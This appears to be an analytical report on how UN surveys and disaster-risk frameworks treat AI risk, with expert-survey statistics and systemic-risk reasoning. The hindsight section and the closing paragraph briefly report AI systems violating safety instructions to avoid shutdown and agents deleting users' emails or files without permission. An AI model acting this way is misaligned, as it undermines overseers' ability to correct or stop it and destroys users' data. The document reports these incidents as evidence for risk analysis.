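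### War moved closer, but climate stayed first

War received most of the attention when the report came out, and the coverage was easy to misread. Xinhua makes clear that large-scale war rose 16 places in imminence, or how soon respondents expect the harm. The allAfrica story says war climbed 16 places "up the rankings" and topped respondents' list of fears. War could not have risen 16 places in importance, since it was already tenth in 2024. Climate change inaction is still first in importance and war is now in the top six, so war has gained between four and eight places.

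Xinhua also lists a global financial crisis and supply chain collapse as up 12 places each, cybersecurity breakdown as up seven and biodiversity decline as down 17. These are almost certainly changes in imminence too, because a 17-place fall in importance for biodiversity would be hard to reconcile with the UN's statement that biorisks and pandemics lost the most importance. AI is not among the large changes Xinhua lists, so the sharp rise in concern about it probably has more to do with importance than with imminence.

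In 2026, 36% of respondents expected large-scale war to affect a significant share of humanity within a year, and 76% expected it within seven years. The 76% has no 2024 equivalent, because the 2024 questionnaire offered "currently occurring" and "in 1-7 years" as its first two options and the UN published war's share only for the second (34%). Part of the shift between the surveys may only reflect the passage of time, since someone who expected a war in 2026 would have chosen "in 1-7 years" in 2024 and "within one year" in 2026 without changing their mind. The UN's 2024 definition of large-scale war also includes wars inside a single country, so the 36% were not necessarily predicting a war between major powers.

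### AI in a more hostile world

Even with these corrections, the political shift is large. War ranks in the top ten in all seven regions, up from three regions in 2024. It is also the only risk in the top six for each of importance, imminence, connections to other risks and lack of preparedness. AI ranks 24th for preparedness, which is among the six worst, but it must fall outside the top six on at least one of the other three measures.

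The UN identified 705 connections between 28 risks, out of a possible 756 if each direction counts separately. If the UN kept the 2024 design, in which each person could give 15 answers about links, 1,300 people could have given up to 19,500 answers, and somebody would have mentioned almost every pair. The strength of the connections is therefore more informative than their number. The strongest, as in 2024, is between geopolitical tension and war.

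According to the story on allAfrica, resource shortages, economic fragmentation, misinformation and weakening multilateral institutions increase geopolitical tension, which makes war more likely. This list doesn't name AI, though some of AI's effects may fall under misinformation. If the UN again accepted only one answer to each question about how risks are linked, few people would have named a smaller contributor to war, such as a military AI system that mistakes an airliner for a missile.

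Tension between states could make AI more dangerous even if the technology did not change. Governments that expect to fight each other have reasons to keep their AI failures secret and to deploy new systems before testing is finished, in case a rival deploys first. They will also find it harder to take the joint action that respondents consider most effective. AI can also increase tension between states, for example if one country fears that another's lead in AI will leave it defenceless. The survey did not test either argument, but both are reasons not to read the ranking as a list of separate problems that compete for money. An agreement between rivals to warn each other about AI failures could reduce both the danger from AI and the danger of war.

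In the second survey, 86% of respondents said that funding for reducing risks was insufficient. The report singles out natural hazards and the collapse of multilateral institutions as particularly underfunded. The collapse of these institutions matters for AI because governments would need them to organise most kinds of joint action on it.

### What became of the 2024 commitments

The second report fulfils at least part of one of the three commitments Guterres made in the first. He had promised to publish a second report by December 2026 that would track changes in perception and, in the UN's words, "provide updates on global risk mitigation progress". It came out about three months early and tracks perceptions, but none of the six key findings on the UN's page for the report describes progress in reducing a risk.

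Neither the United Nations page nor the UN News story mentions the other two commitments, the task team on the information ecosystem and the procedures for complex global shocks. The UN may still have delivered both, because they were internal measures that officials could have completed without much publicity. UN officials had set up a team to work on complex shocks by mid-2025, but it had a different job from the one on mis- and disinformation, so its existence does not show whether the UN met both commitments.

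Of the two, the procedures probably matter more for AI. A task team can take months to study fake videos, but UN officials would have only hours to work out who should contact whom if a failure like the cloud outage spread across several continents.

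## The Advisory Body's survey of experts on AI risk

AI is one of 28 entries in the Global Risk Reports, so the scores show little about which harms from AI people have in mind. In May 2024, the last month of its first global risk survey, the UN asked 348 experts from 68 countries about those harms. This separate survey, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check (the Pulse Check), was conducted on behalf of the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI. The results are in an annex to the Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024).

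71% of respondents were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. They worried most about damage to the reliability of information, and least about AI systems doing things that nobody intended. The 18 months ended in November 2025, and there is now some evidence to compare with the low ranking of unintended actions.

### Who answered

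The Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, which also housed the Advisory Body's secretariat, ran the survey from 13 to 25 May. Its staff invited people from their own contacts and those of the Advisory Body, including participants in the "deep dives", which were expert discussions of single topics such as health or children. They invited more people while the survey was open, particularly from regions that often have little say in debates about AI. Early respondents and regional networks suggested many of these additional invitees.

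As with the global risk survey, the UN did not publish how many people it invited to the Pulse Check. The closest available comparison is a survey on the opportunities of AI that the same office ran in August 2024. Of the more than 1,000 people invited to that survey, 121 answered, or at most 12%. If the Pulse Check's response rate was no higher, the great majority of invited experts did not answer.

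Half the respondents (175) were nationals of countries in the Western European and Others Group (WEOG), a UN regional group that includes Western Europe, the United States, Canada and Australia. These countries have about an eighth of the world's people. Another 67 respondents were from Africa, 63 from Asia and the Pacific, 30 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 13 from Eastern Europe. By country, 72 were from the United States, compared with 16 from India and 14 from China. The sample was even more Western by residence, with 198 respondents living in WEOG countries.

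The Advisory Body called this "a strong, balanced global sample". It is balanced between WEOG and the rest of the world, and nearly so between men (191) and women (155). It is not balanced by population, but a survey of experts could also reasonably reflect where AI specialists are, and they are concentrated in a few countries. China is one of those countries, and its 14 respondents are very few relative to either its population or its number of AI specialists.

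The UN describes the Pulse Check as "the most comprehensive global horizon scanning exercise on AI risks to date" in its library record of the High-level Advisory Body on AI's report. The number of countries represented supports this claim better than the number of experts surveyed, which averages about five per country.

The experts surveyed were more likely to specialise in AI policy than in building AI systems. About three quarters reported expertise in the politics, law or ethics of AI and technology, while only 127 (36%) had technical experience of training or developing AI. About half worked in academia.

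The deep dives probably influenced which specialists the UN could reach. They covered education, intellectual property, agriculture, gender, the environment and the future of work, among other topics, and three sessions dealt with peace and security. No session focused on AI agents or loss of control, so researchers who study those problems may have been scarce in the sample. This cannot explain the whole ranking, because the environment, intellectual property and work all had their own sessions and still ranked in the bottom half.

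### The question and the 14 areas

Respondents rated their "current level of concern" that existing or new harms from AI would become substantially more serious, more widespread or both in the next 18 months. They used a five-point scale from "not concerned" (1) to "very concerned" (5), giving one rating for AI as a whole and one for each of 14 areas that the Advisory Body offered as examples.

Six of the fourteen risk areas describe who or what causes the harm: states at war, states acting against individuals, non-state actors such as criminals, companies, a single AI system acting on its own, and several AI systems interacting. The other eight mostly describe what is harmed, such as workers, the environment or human rights. The two groups overlap. A government's use of AI to spy on its citizens fits both state use against individuals and human rights violations. Deception by an AI agent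 could count as an unintended autonomous action or as damage to the reliability of information.

The table gives the share of respondents who were concerned or very concerned about each area, and the average ratings of four groups.

| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned | WEOG | Other regions | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 | 4.02 | 4.43 |
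| State use in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 | 4.05 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 | 3.95 | 4.28 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 | 4.01 | 4.06 |
| Discrimination | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 | 3.61 | 4.21 |
| State use that harms individuals | 65% | 3.80 | 3.85 | 3.70 | 3.98 |
| Human rights violations | 61% | 3.70 | 3.86 | 3.49 | 4.12 |
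| Corporate use that harms customers | 61% | 3.54 | 3.83 | 3.48 | 3.92 |
| Inaccurate information in critical fields | 58% | 3.53 | 3.88 | 3.50 | 3.97 |
| Environmental harms | 55% | 3.51 | 3.57 | 3.29 | 3.83 |
| Violation of intellectual property | 54% | 3.49 | 3.62 | 3.43 | 3.72 |
| Harms to labour | 52% | 3.36 | 3.54 | 3.37 | 3.53 |
| Unintended autonomous actions | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 | 3.01 | 3.26 |
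| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 | 2.88 | 3.16 |

The order of the first four areas means little, because even a random sample of 348 people would give shares of this size a margin of error of four or five percentage points. The gap between harms to labour and unintended autonomous actions is more reliable.

Unintended autonomous actions and unintended interactions among AI systems were the only areas where fewer than half of respondents were concerned or very concerned. For autonomous actions, 16% were very concerned and 26% concerned. The questionnaire's examples were loss of human control over autonomous agents and deceptive or manipulative actions by them; the category excluded autonomous weapons. For interactions, such as trading programs that collude or set off a market crash, 11% were very concerned and 27% concerned.

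These two results show mild concern rather than dismissal. Another 26% were "somewhat concerned" about autonomous actions, and about a third were slightly concerned or not concerned at all. The number of people with no opinion is also unclear, because the UN removed blank and "don't know" answers before calculating the percentages but labelled every area as if all 348 people had rated it. The UN probably removed more answers on unfamiliar subjects, such as interactions among AI systems, than on familiar ones.

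The UN also asked respondents which emerging trends could have the most surprising or significant effect on AI risks over the 18 months. One in six of those who were very concerned about unintended harms named agentic systems, which was probably no more than about 15 people.

Respondents agreed much more about the pace of AI. Compared with the previous three months, 74% expected technical change to speed up, 89% expected adoption to speed up, and nobody expected adoption to slow. Half had become more concerned about AI harms in the past three months, and almost nobody had become less concerned.

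### Who worried more

Women were more concerned than men in all 14 areas, by about a third of a point on average. The gap was widest for human rights violations (0.63) and discrimination (0.60), and close to zero for malicious use by non-state actors (0.05). More of the men had technical expertise, and more of the women had expertise in policy, law or ethics. But this difference does not account for the gap in overall concern, because women had higher averages than men both among respondents with technical expertise (4.07 to 3.89) and among the rest (4.17 to 3.82).

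Technical expertise made little difference. People who had trained or developed AI averaged 3.95 for overall concern, and everyone else averaged 4.00. The annex is not precise enough to support any conclusion from this 0.05-point difference, because it gives the overall average as 3.98 in some charts and 3.93 in another, while its percentages imply 3.89. In each individual area, the technical group's average was within 0.2 points of the whole sample's. A sample of only AI developers would therefore still have put autonomous actions near the bottom, at least if they resembled the ones who answered.

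Respondents from outside WEOG were more concerned in 12 of the 14 areas, though by only 0.13 points on average. The gaps stand out for inaccurate information in critical fields, such as a wrong diagnosis by a medical AI system, and for unintended autonomous actions, where concern averaged 2.95 in WEOG countries and 3.28 elsewhere. Average concern about autonomous actions was between 3.31 and 3.33 in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Asia and the Pacific, so no single region produced that gap. The gap is also slightly larger than chance would usually produce between two random samples of this size. But the two groups differed more in how worried they were than in their priorities, since autonomous actions ranked last of the 14 areas in WEOG countries and second to last elsewhere.

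The Advisory Body took the regional differences as a sign that people from all parts of the world must help define AI risks. The survey results are a weak reason for this, though there are other good ones. Both groups had the same four areas at the top and the same five at the bottom, so surveying only WEOG nationals would have produced nearly the same list. Leaving out women would have changed it more, because they ranked discrimination third and men ranked it sixth.

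The sample may still understate how much regions disagree. Of the 173 respondents from outside WEOG, 38 lived in a WEOG country, and most had probably heard about the survey through the UN's networks or a colleague's recommendation. People in the same international networks are likely to have read the same reports.

Respondents from Asia and the Pacific were the least concerned about AI overall, with an average of 3.79, against 4.26 in Africa. Yet in the global risk survey of the same spring, AI ranked among the top ten risks in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia. Both results could be true, because the two surveys defined regions differently and the global risk survey compared AI with other dangers. But both samples were small, so it is easy to read too much into the regional figures.

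### What a concerned expert may believe

A short horizon has some advantages, because experts know more about the next 18 months than about 2050, the horizon of the global risk survey, and governments find it easier to act on near-term problems. But it also changes the meaning of a low rating. Someone who expected humans to lose control of AI systems in 2035, with terrible results, could truthfully have answered "not concerned" in May 2024. The Pulse Check therefore shows only that fewer experts expected the danger from autonomous AI to get much worse by November 2025, not that they considered it minor.

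The question was also about change in harm rather than its size. An expert who thought that biased hiring software was already doing great damage, but expected the damage to stay the same, had no reason to report concern. The phrase "more serious and/or widespread" covers two different developments. Harms can spread simply because more people use AI, even if each system becomes safer. Since 89% of respondents expected adoption to speed up, a high level of concern about more widespread harm was almost inevitable.

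Above all, "concern" combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Suppose one expert is certain that fake videos will disrupt several elections, and another thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI agent will cause a disaster a thousand times as harmful. The expected harm in the second case is ten times as great. But both experts might answer "very concerned", or the second might answer "slightly concerned" because the disaster will probably not happen, so a reader of the results cannot tell the two cases apart.

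In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave probabilities, and their priorities differed from those in the Pulse Check. Even assuming that governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for five of 24 risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Environmental harm came only tenth in the Pulse Check, and damage to information, which came first there, is not among the five.

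The wording of the questions is probably not the only reason the results differ. The second group of experts answered in late 2025, about 18 months after the first, and looked further ahead. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if many respondents in 2024 gave their highest ratings to common, visible harms, whether or not those harms could become catastrophic.

### The 18 months in hindsight

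Evidence that AI agents act against instructions has grown since the survey. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the General Assembly created, found that AI systems in laboratory tests had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking. Laboratory tests can provoke behaviour that might never occur in ordinary use, so *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for incidents outside the laboratory. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) describes nearly 700 real cases that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, documented. In some, an AI system deleted emails or files without permission. The centre's observatory has recorded more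 than 1,600 loss-of-control incidents in 2026, according to Eastern Eye (2026). Survey respondents worried least about interactions among AI systems, but the Panel considers these risks still poorly understood, so the low concern in 2024 may have been due more to a lack of research than to low risk.

This evidence does not prove the respondents wrong, because the 1,600 incidents date from after the survey's horizon. The observatory finds incidents through posts on X, mostly by software developers, so it misses those that nobody noticed or posted. Its count also rises as more people use agents and learn to report their failures. An incident such as a deleted inbox is also far from catastrophic. Respondents who expected little serious harm from autonomous AI by November 2025 were probably right, but their ranking would have been a poor guide to what to monitor next. A government that had used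 it in 2024 to decide where to build expertise would have left AI agents until last, shortly before they came into wide use.

### Asking who is harmed

In its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (December 2023), the UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body called compiling a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time "a fool's errand". It argued that AI has too many uses, and that both the technology and its uses change too quickly. It proposed starting from the people and things that AI could harm, and sorting risks by "existing or potential vulnerability".

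The final version of this classification has four headings. The individuals heading has entries for dignity, physical and mental health, human rights, and opportunities such as education, jobs and housing. The politics and society heading covers discrimination against groups, national and international security, democracy, the rule of law and trust. The economy heading includes the concentration of power, dependence on technology, and the stability of financial systems and critical infrastructure. The environment heading has one entry, excessive use of energy, water and materials. The interim report had six headings, with separate ones for groups and for values and norms.

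This approach has a practical advantage over a list of technologies or failures, because a government that starts from the victim can act before anyone has classified the technique. Criminals who clone a relative's voice to extract money from an elderly person are using a new technique, but they rely on older problems that a government can already address, namely the victim's isolation, trust in a familiar voice, and a bank that lets large transfers through. This matters most for countries that have no influence over the companies that build AI, since they can make their own people and institutions harder to harm even if they can't make the systems safer.

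It also reveals harms that don't show up in averages. The Advisory Body uses children as its example. A chatbot that most adults can stop using when they choose may be addictive for a ten-year-old, and a test on adult users would miss this. The Advisory Body therefore wanted developers to assess the effects on children separately and to involve children in design.

The Pulse Check shows how hard the idea is to apply globally. The UN asked respondents which people or systems they feared AI might harm in the following 18 months, and 188 gave a usable answer. The most common answers were the global South (46) and marginalised communities (43). Naming the global South expresses a concern about fairness, but it gives a health ministry or a school very little to act on because the category includes most of humanity.

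The Advisory Body also applies the principle behind its classification inconsistently. It uses "vulnerability" more loosely than disaster specialists do, for anyone or anything that AI might affect. Several entries describe sources of harm rather than victims: power concentration, overuse of AI and excessive energy use.

The Advisory Body hoped that its approach would help to show who is accountable, but knowing who is harmed does not establish who should prevent the harm. If a chatbot harms a child, the fault may lie with the developer, the school that chose the product or the regulator that allowed it, and finding out requires tracing the cause. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* treated vulnerability and responsibility as separate questions. Its experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility to developers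 of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

The approach works least well for harm that would fall on everyone at once. Vulnerability matters in most disasters, even very large ones, because the poor usually suffer first and recover last. But if humans permanently lost control of powerful AI systems, being rich, healthy or well governed might protect nobody. The only useful remedy would then be to deal with the hazard itself, for example by testing systems before release or by not building some of them. A classification based on who is vulnerable has no natural place for such a risk, because everyone would be equally vulnerable.

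In its interim report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI mentioned fears that uncontrollable AI could pose an existential threat, and noted that experts disagree on whether and how to assess this. In its final report, it wrote that its members had met people who feared extinction and people who expected boundless benefits, and that it did not know which future was more likely. It chose to focus on near-term risks and opportunities, which is defensible for a group with a year to produce proposals that governments might accept. But the final classification has no entry for extinction or loss of control over AI systems, and a survey about the next 18 months was unlikely to change that.

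The interim report had also promised to develop the classification into a framework for assessing risk. The final version is still a set of headings with examples. It has no method for judging how likely or how large a harm would be, or how one harm leads to another. The cloud outage would appear under access to health care, technological dependency and critical infrastructure, with nothing to connect the three.

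## AI in the UN's disaster risk assessments

The UN's disaster office, UNDRR, has spent years studying how a failure in one place spreads through trade, power supply and communications. The Advisory Body's classification leaves out connections of this kind. UNDRR's work on systemic risk mostly uses examples such as droughts, floods and financial crises. AI plays a small part in it, mainly as a tool for analysing disasters, and UNDRR's list of 281 hazards has no entry for AI. But UNDRR's ideas about systemic risk apply well to some AI risks, particularly the risk that many users of one system fail at the same time.

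### From single hazards to systemic risk

In the 1990s the UN relied mainly on science and engineering to reduce losses from natural hazards such as floods and earthquakes. In 1994 governments broadened this approach with the Yokohama Strategy, which emphasised the social and economic reasons the same storm does more harm in one place than another. Under the Hyogo Framework, which ran from 2005 to 2015, governments also promised to address the underlying causes of risk. UNDRR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction* (2019) concludes that they made the least progress on this promise, and that few countries considered how the risks they faced depended on each other.

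The Sendai Framework of 2015 covers technological, biological and other human-made hazards as well as natural ones, so UNDRR's remit is broad enough to include AI. UNDRR went further in its 2019 report, declaring that "the era of hazard-by-hazard risk reduction is over". *Systemic risks, the Sendai Framework and the 2030 Agenda*, an online version of the report's chapter on systemic risk, compares that approach to looking at the Himalayas from above the clouds, where the peaks look separate although the mountains join further down.

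UNDRR proposed its own definition of systemic risk in 2019 because experts had no agreed vocabulary. It defined the term as a risk within a system that can damage the whole system when something about it changes. People do not consider such a system risky, so they generally do not monitor it. One of UNDRR's examples is a housing bubble, which nobody sees until small fluctuations burst it.

*Systemic Risk* (Sillmann, Christensen and colleagues, 2022), a briefing note for UNDRR and the International Science Council, uses the term more simply to mean impacts that spread within and between systems through movements of people, goods, capital and information. A risk can meet this description even if everyone knows about it.

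*Our World at Risk*, UNDRR's 2022 *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction*, keeps the traditional formula in which risk depends on hazard, exposure and vulnerability. It adds that systemic risk now arises through connected digital and physical infrastructure, global supply chains, urbanisation and human mobility. It also criticises governments for managing risk as if each effect had one well-understood cause.

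### How bad harvests become a food crisis

Food is one of UNDRR's most detailed examples. A few regions grow much of the world's grain. In its 2019 report, UNDRR considered what would happen if several of them had bad harvests in the same year, an event researchers call multiple breadbasket failure.

Trade makes these regions and their customers depend on each other. In most years this protects importers, who can buy elsewhere when one region has a drought. But it can also leave a country with good weather short of affordable food because of a drought on another continent.

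Trade can make up for one bad harvest, but if harvests fail in several regions at once, the system may cross a threshold beyond which each further failure does more damage than the last. For example, a country that stores enough grain for one bad year has none left if a second follows.

Feedback can push the system towards that threshold. In 2022, India's wheat yields fell by 10% to 15% and its production forecast dropped from 110 to 99 million tonnes, according to *Systemic risk*, a page on UNDRR's PreventionWeb platform. World prices rose suddenly, and India banned most wheat exports to protect its own supply. Such a ban takes grain off the world market, which raises prices further and gives other governments a reason to ban exports too. The war between Russia and Ukraine was also disrupting exports from the Black Sea, so importers faced two unrelated shocks at once.

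The damage can then spread to other sectors, and shocks from those sectors can make the food crisis worse. Drought and heat reduced harvests before the food price crisis of 2007–2008, but energy shocks, exchange rates and government policy amplified the effect on prices. UNDRR's diagram of a systemic failure extends to food riots, migration and war. It shows no probabilities, so it is more useful for finding connections than for prioritizing them.

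Assessing each region separately would miss much of this danger, even if every assessment were accurate. Suppose three grain regions each have a 10% chance of a failed harvest in any year. If the harvests are independent, all three fail together about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose weather patterns connect the regions, so that when one fails, a second fails 30% of the time, and when two fail, the third fails half the time. All three then fail together about once in 67 years, or 15 times as often, although each region's own risk is still 10%.

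Real disasters often follow this pattern. UNDRR notes that extreme floods tend to be more closely correlated between places than ordinary ones, and that rivers in Central and Eastern Europe often peak together because the same atmospheric conditions affect them. Modellers can allow for this with a copula, a function that combines the separate probabilities for each place into a joint one. For two rivers with peak flows X and Y, it gives

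P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

F(x) and G(y) are the probabilities that each river stays below a certain level, and the copula C describes how closely the two levels rise and fall together. A modeller needs a long record of each river to estimate F and G, but estimating C for extreme floods requires records of both rivers flooding badly at the same time, which are far rarer.

### Is "systemic risk" a useful term?

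One objection to the term "systemic risk" is that it can apply to almost anything. UNDRR describes the Earth as "a system of systems", which may be true but does not help a finance minister decide what to fund. Its 2019 definition, by contrast, is too narrow, because it covers only risks that people do not generally track. That would exclude climate change, which thousands of scientists track and which UNDRR also calls a systemic risk.

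A more serious objection is that nobody can measure systemic risk well. UNDRR largely concedes this. It wrote in 2019 that turning the uncertainties of complex systems into acceptable risk figures was "very difficult, even impossible", and that one could call existing approaches "a collection of failed attempts". It also reported that early warning models had put the probability of a financial crisis in the United States in 2007 at between 0.6% and 1%. The crisis does not prove that estimate wrong, since events with a 1% probability do happen, but the estimate gave nobody much reason to prepare. The idea of systemic risk is of limited use to a government if it explains crises only afterwards.

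The term can also obscure who is responsible. UNDRR wrote that risk results from decisions "we all make, either individually or collectively". This description is reasonable for greenhouse gas emissions, but for a faulty AI model it would understate the developer's responsibility.

Jana Sillmann, who led the work on the briefing note, defends the concept of systemic risk. According to the International Science Council, she argues that systemic risks differ from conventional ones because they cross borders and depend on how the parts of a system are connected. She told CICERO, a Norwegian climate research centre, that numbers alone will "never be enough" to understand them. She is probably right, but in saying so she concedes part of the critics' case.

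The better defence is a practical one: looking for systemic risk leads people to ask whether three harvests can fail together, which they have no reason to ask if they assess regions separately. Such questions can sometimes be answered with numbers. For the 2025 Global Assessment Report, IIASA, a research institute in Austria, analysed how combinations of hazards affect public finances. It found that in 61 vulnerable countries, the annual probability of disasters large enough to cause a fiscal crisis may exceed 10%.

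The term "systemic risk" is therefore most useful when the person using it specifies the system, the connections and what could spread along them. For example, a regulator can investigate a claim that most hospitals in a country use the same AI model to check prescriptions, while the claim that AI is a systemic risk is too vague to test.

### AI in the Global Assessment Reports

UNDRR discussed AI at some length in the 2019 chapter on systemic risk, and was mostly hopeful about it. It wanted to combine AI with human judgement to model the links between economies, health and the environment, and to spot early signs of trouble, which it expected would save lives and reduce damage. It also said that AI cannot solve governance problems that depend on trust between people, and that AI's decisions can be discriminatory or hard to explain.

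The chapter also contains two warnings about AI. UNDRR called AI a "double-edged sword" in cybersecurity because it can help both defenders and attackers, and it worried about attacks on AI systems that control physical machinery. In a passage on food, it listed several features of modern farming that could increase the risk from cyberattacks, including growing reliance on AI-equipped machines such as milking robots. In disaster research terms, AI strengthens an existing hazard in the first case and makes farms more vulnerable to it in the second. Both warnings concern human attackers, not AI systems that act against their users' instructions.

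UNDRR listed "unregulated digitalization" among the possible triggers of another global shock like that of 2008, alongside armed conflict, pandemics and extreme climate events. The list does not name AI.

In a 2022 report, UNDRR counted digital infrastructure among the channels through which systemic risk arises. This would include the servers that run AI services, but UNDRR was describing networks in general. In its summary of the report, the UN named the economy, the environment and equality, but not technology, as the challenges that governments can no longer treat separately.

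The 2025 report focuses on the financial losses from disasters. Direct losses come to about $202 billion a year, and the total exceeds $2.3 trillion when UNDRR includes cascading effects and damage to ecosystems. The report's online summary, *Resilience Pays* (2025), describes several feedback loops behind these losses. In one, a disaster reduces incomes and tax revenue, so the government borrows more at higher interest rates and has less to spend on preparing for the next disaster.

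UNDRR attributes the growing risk of disasters to more frequent and intense hazards, unsafe urbanisation and ineffective development. Its report presents AI as a tool for reducing this risk rather than as a cause of it. In the recommendations, UNDRR suggests that machine learning and "the appropriate use of artificial intelligence" can speed up the analysis of trends. Because the report is about the cost of storms, droughts and earthquakes, its treatment of AI is weak evidence of whether UNDRR considers AI safe.

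But using AI as a tool can also create a systemic risk. If dozens of weather services relied on one AI forecasting model, a single flaw could cause all of them to miss the same storm. Each service might still be right to adopt the model, because it could be more accurate than what the service used before. UNDRR's own framework is well suited to finding this kind of problem and would be worth applying to the tools UNDRR recommends.

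### Why AI is not on the hazard list

UNDRR declared the end of hazard-by-hazard risk reduction in 2019, and in 2020 it published a list of 302 separate hazards with the International Science Council. The list is compatible with that declaration, since people need agreed names for hazards before they can describe the links between them. PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) contains the revised list of 281 hazards, with a profile of each one's definition, causes, effects and management.

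In 2017, the UN General Assembly adopted a definition of a hazard as any process, phenomenon or human activity that may harm people, property, the economy, society or the environment. Because this would cover almost anything, UNDRR and the International Science Council's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025) sets out three further conditions: a hazard must be able to affect a community, it must have a measurable location and duration, and people must have ways both to prevent it and to respond to it.

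Some AI risks would meet all three conditions. The failure of an AI system that controls a power grid affects a community, happens at a particular place and time, and allows operators to take measures before and after it. Gradual harms such as bias in recruitment would be harder to fit to the second condition. A permanent loss of human control over AI could fail the third, because there might be no way to respond once it had happened. The conditions are sensible for a list that disaster managers use daily, but they could exclude a danger because it is so severe.

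The compilers also left out cascading hazards, underlying drivers of risk such as climate change, and complex human activities that they could not reduce to a few specific hazards. AI as a whole could be missing from the list for similar reasons, so its absence is not evidence that UNDRR considers it harmless.

The more revealing omission is in the detail. Of the 281 hazards, 50 are technological, and seven of those are cyber hazards:

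- malware
- data breaches
- denial of service, in which attackers overload a system
- advanced persistent threats, in which intruders stay inside a network for a long time
- supply chain attacks, in which they reach their victims through a supplier
- phishing and similar deception
- cyberbullying

The previous list had eight cyber hazards, including misconfigured software and outages. In the 2025 revision, experts reorganised five of them into four new entries, all describing hostile acts. A data breach can still happen by accident, but the list no longer has a cyber entry for software that simply malfunctions. The faulty update in the cloud outage would have fitted the old list better. The new list does have entries for its consequences, such as power outages, supply chain failure and critical infrastructure failure.

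UNDRR uses the names on the list in the databases where governments record disaster losses. Because AI is not on the list, a country that suffered a blackout caused by an AI failure would probably record a power outage, and the statistics might not show AI's role. The revised profiles also include diagrams of which hazards trigger others. These diagrams identify hazards by their numbers on the list, so AI cannot appear in them as a trigger, though the text of a profile could still mention it.

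Past losses in turn influence which hazards get an entry. When chemists revised their part of the list, they gave ammonium nitrate its own profile because of the number and scale of past explosions, and decided against one for phosphine because incidents with it tend to be much smaller. If other experts apply the same test to AI, it may not get an entry until it has caused a large disaster, and someone would also have to trace the losses to AI.

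Adding AI would not be difficult. The new numbering system leaves room for more hazards in each group, and UNDRR and the International Science Council recommend that future revisions search more thoroughly for emerging ones. They also introduced general profiles for groups of similar hazards, such as toxic gases. A general profile on failures of automated systems might work better than one on AI, because it would also cover accidents with ordinary software and would not become outdated with each new type of model.

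### What carries over to AI

UNDRR's framework fits AI best where many organisations depend on the same supplier or service. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, a major medical supplier there could not maintain production. Hospitals around the world faced a critical shortage of intravenous bags, and the cost of the bags rose by 600%. UNDRR also describes how a satellite navigation failure could delay deliveries and disrupt food and health services that seem independent. The shared provider in the cloud outage is a similar weak point.

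When many institutions depend on the same AI model, their failures become correlated. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each use software that fails on one day in 100. If they all use unrelated products, about ten hospitals have a failure on a typical day, and their neighbours can take some of the patients. If they all use one AI model that fails everywhere at once, all 1,000 have a failure on the same day, about once every 100 days. Each hospital's failure rate is the same in both cases, so averages can hide the difference. In practice, copies of a model will not always fail together, since a flaw may appear only with certain patients or settings. A regulator would need to know how often they do, which is the same problem as estimating the copula for two rivers.

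Measures that limit cascading disruption from disasters also apply to AI failures. In 2011, floods in Bangkok stopped production at factories that supplied parts to manufacturers in Japan and elsewhere. Most of the suppliers were small firms, and few had contingency plans. The floods encouraged work on business continuity across the region, and in the Philippines a partnership between companies and the government has since trained around 7,000 business owners. A plan for working without electricity or a key supplier is useful whether a flood or an AI failure causes the disruption, so governments can reduce this part of the risk without settling how dangerous AI is.

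One difference is that a drought develops over weeks or months, which gives importers time to find other suppliers, while a software failure can reach every customer within minutes. Early warning is therefore less useful for software failures, and backups that are already in place matter more.

### Where disaster methods fall short

Disaster specialists often summarise risk as an average annual loss. They multiply each possible event's cost by its yearly probability, then add up the results. A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year and a cost of $10 billion adds $100 million to the total. The calculation requires a record long enough to show how often such floods occur, and no comparable record exists for AI.

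UNDRR has given two rather different accounts of this method's limits. In 2019 it wrote that such calculations become "untenable" when hazards include industrial accidents, epidemics and agricultural blights. In 2025 it wrote that what looks like unpredictable volatility can be turned into probabilities and expected losses. The later statement is about physical disasters, for which it is often reasonable, but AI has more in common with the industrial accidents in the 2019 statement.

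Records of AI incidents, such as those of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, mostly count reports rather than losses. The OECD's monitor, for instance, draws on news articles and includes warnings as well as actual harm. One entry, *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps as Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Outpaces* (2026), covers research by a security company warning that companies' use of AI agents could plausibly lead to breaches. Such entries help to identify possible hazards, but nobody can calculate an average loss from them. Disaster statistics are also imperfect, and UNDRR says that countries significantly underreport their losses, but many decades of flood records are still a much better basis for an estimate than a few years of news about AI.

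AI also changes so fast that much of any record would concern systems no longer in use. Unlike earthquakes, some AI systems can also respond to the measures people take against them, as in the laboratory tests where they violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Disaster specialists already deal with other hazards that adapt. Their list includes antimicrobial resistance, which develops in response to the drugs doctors use, and armed conflict, in which each side plans around the other's defences. Methods that treat the hazard as fixed will be unreliable for AI.

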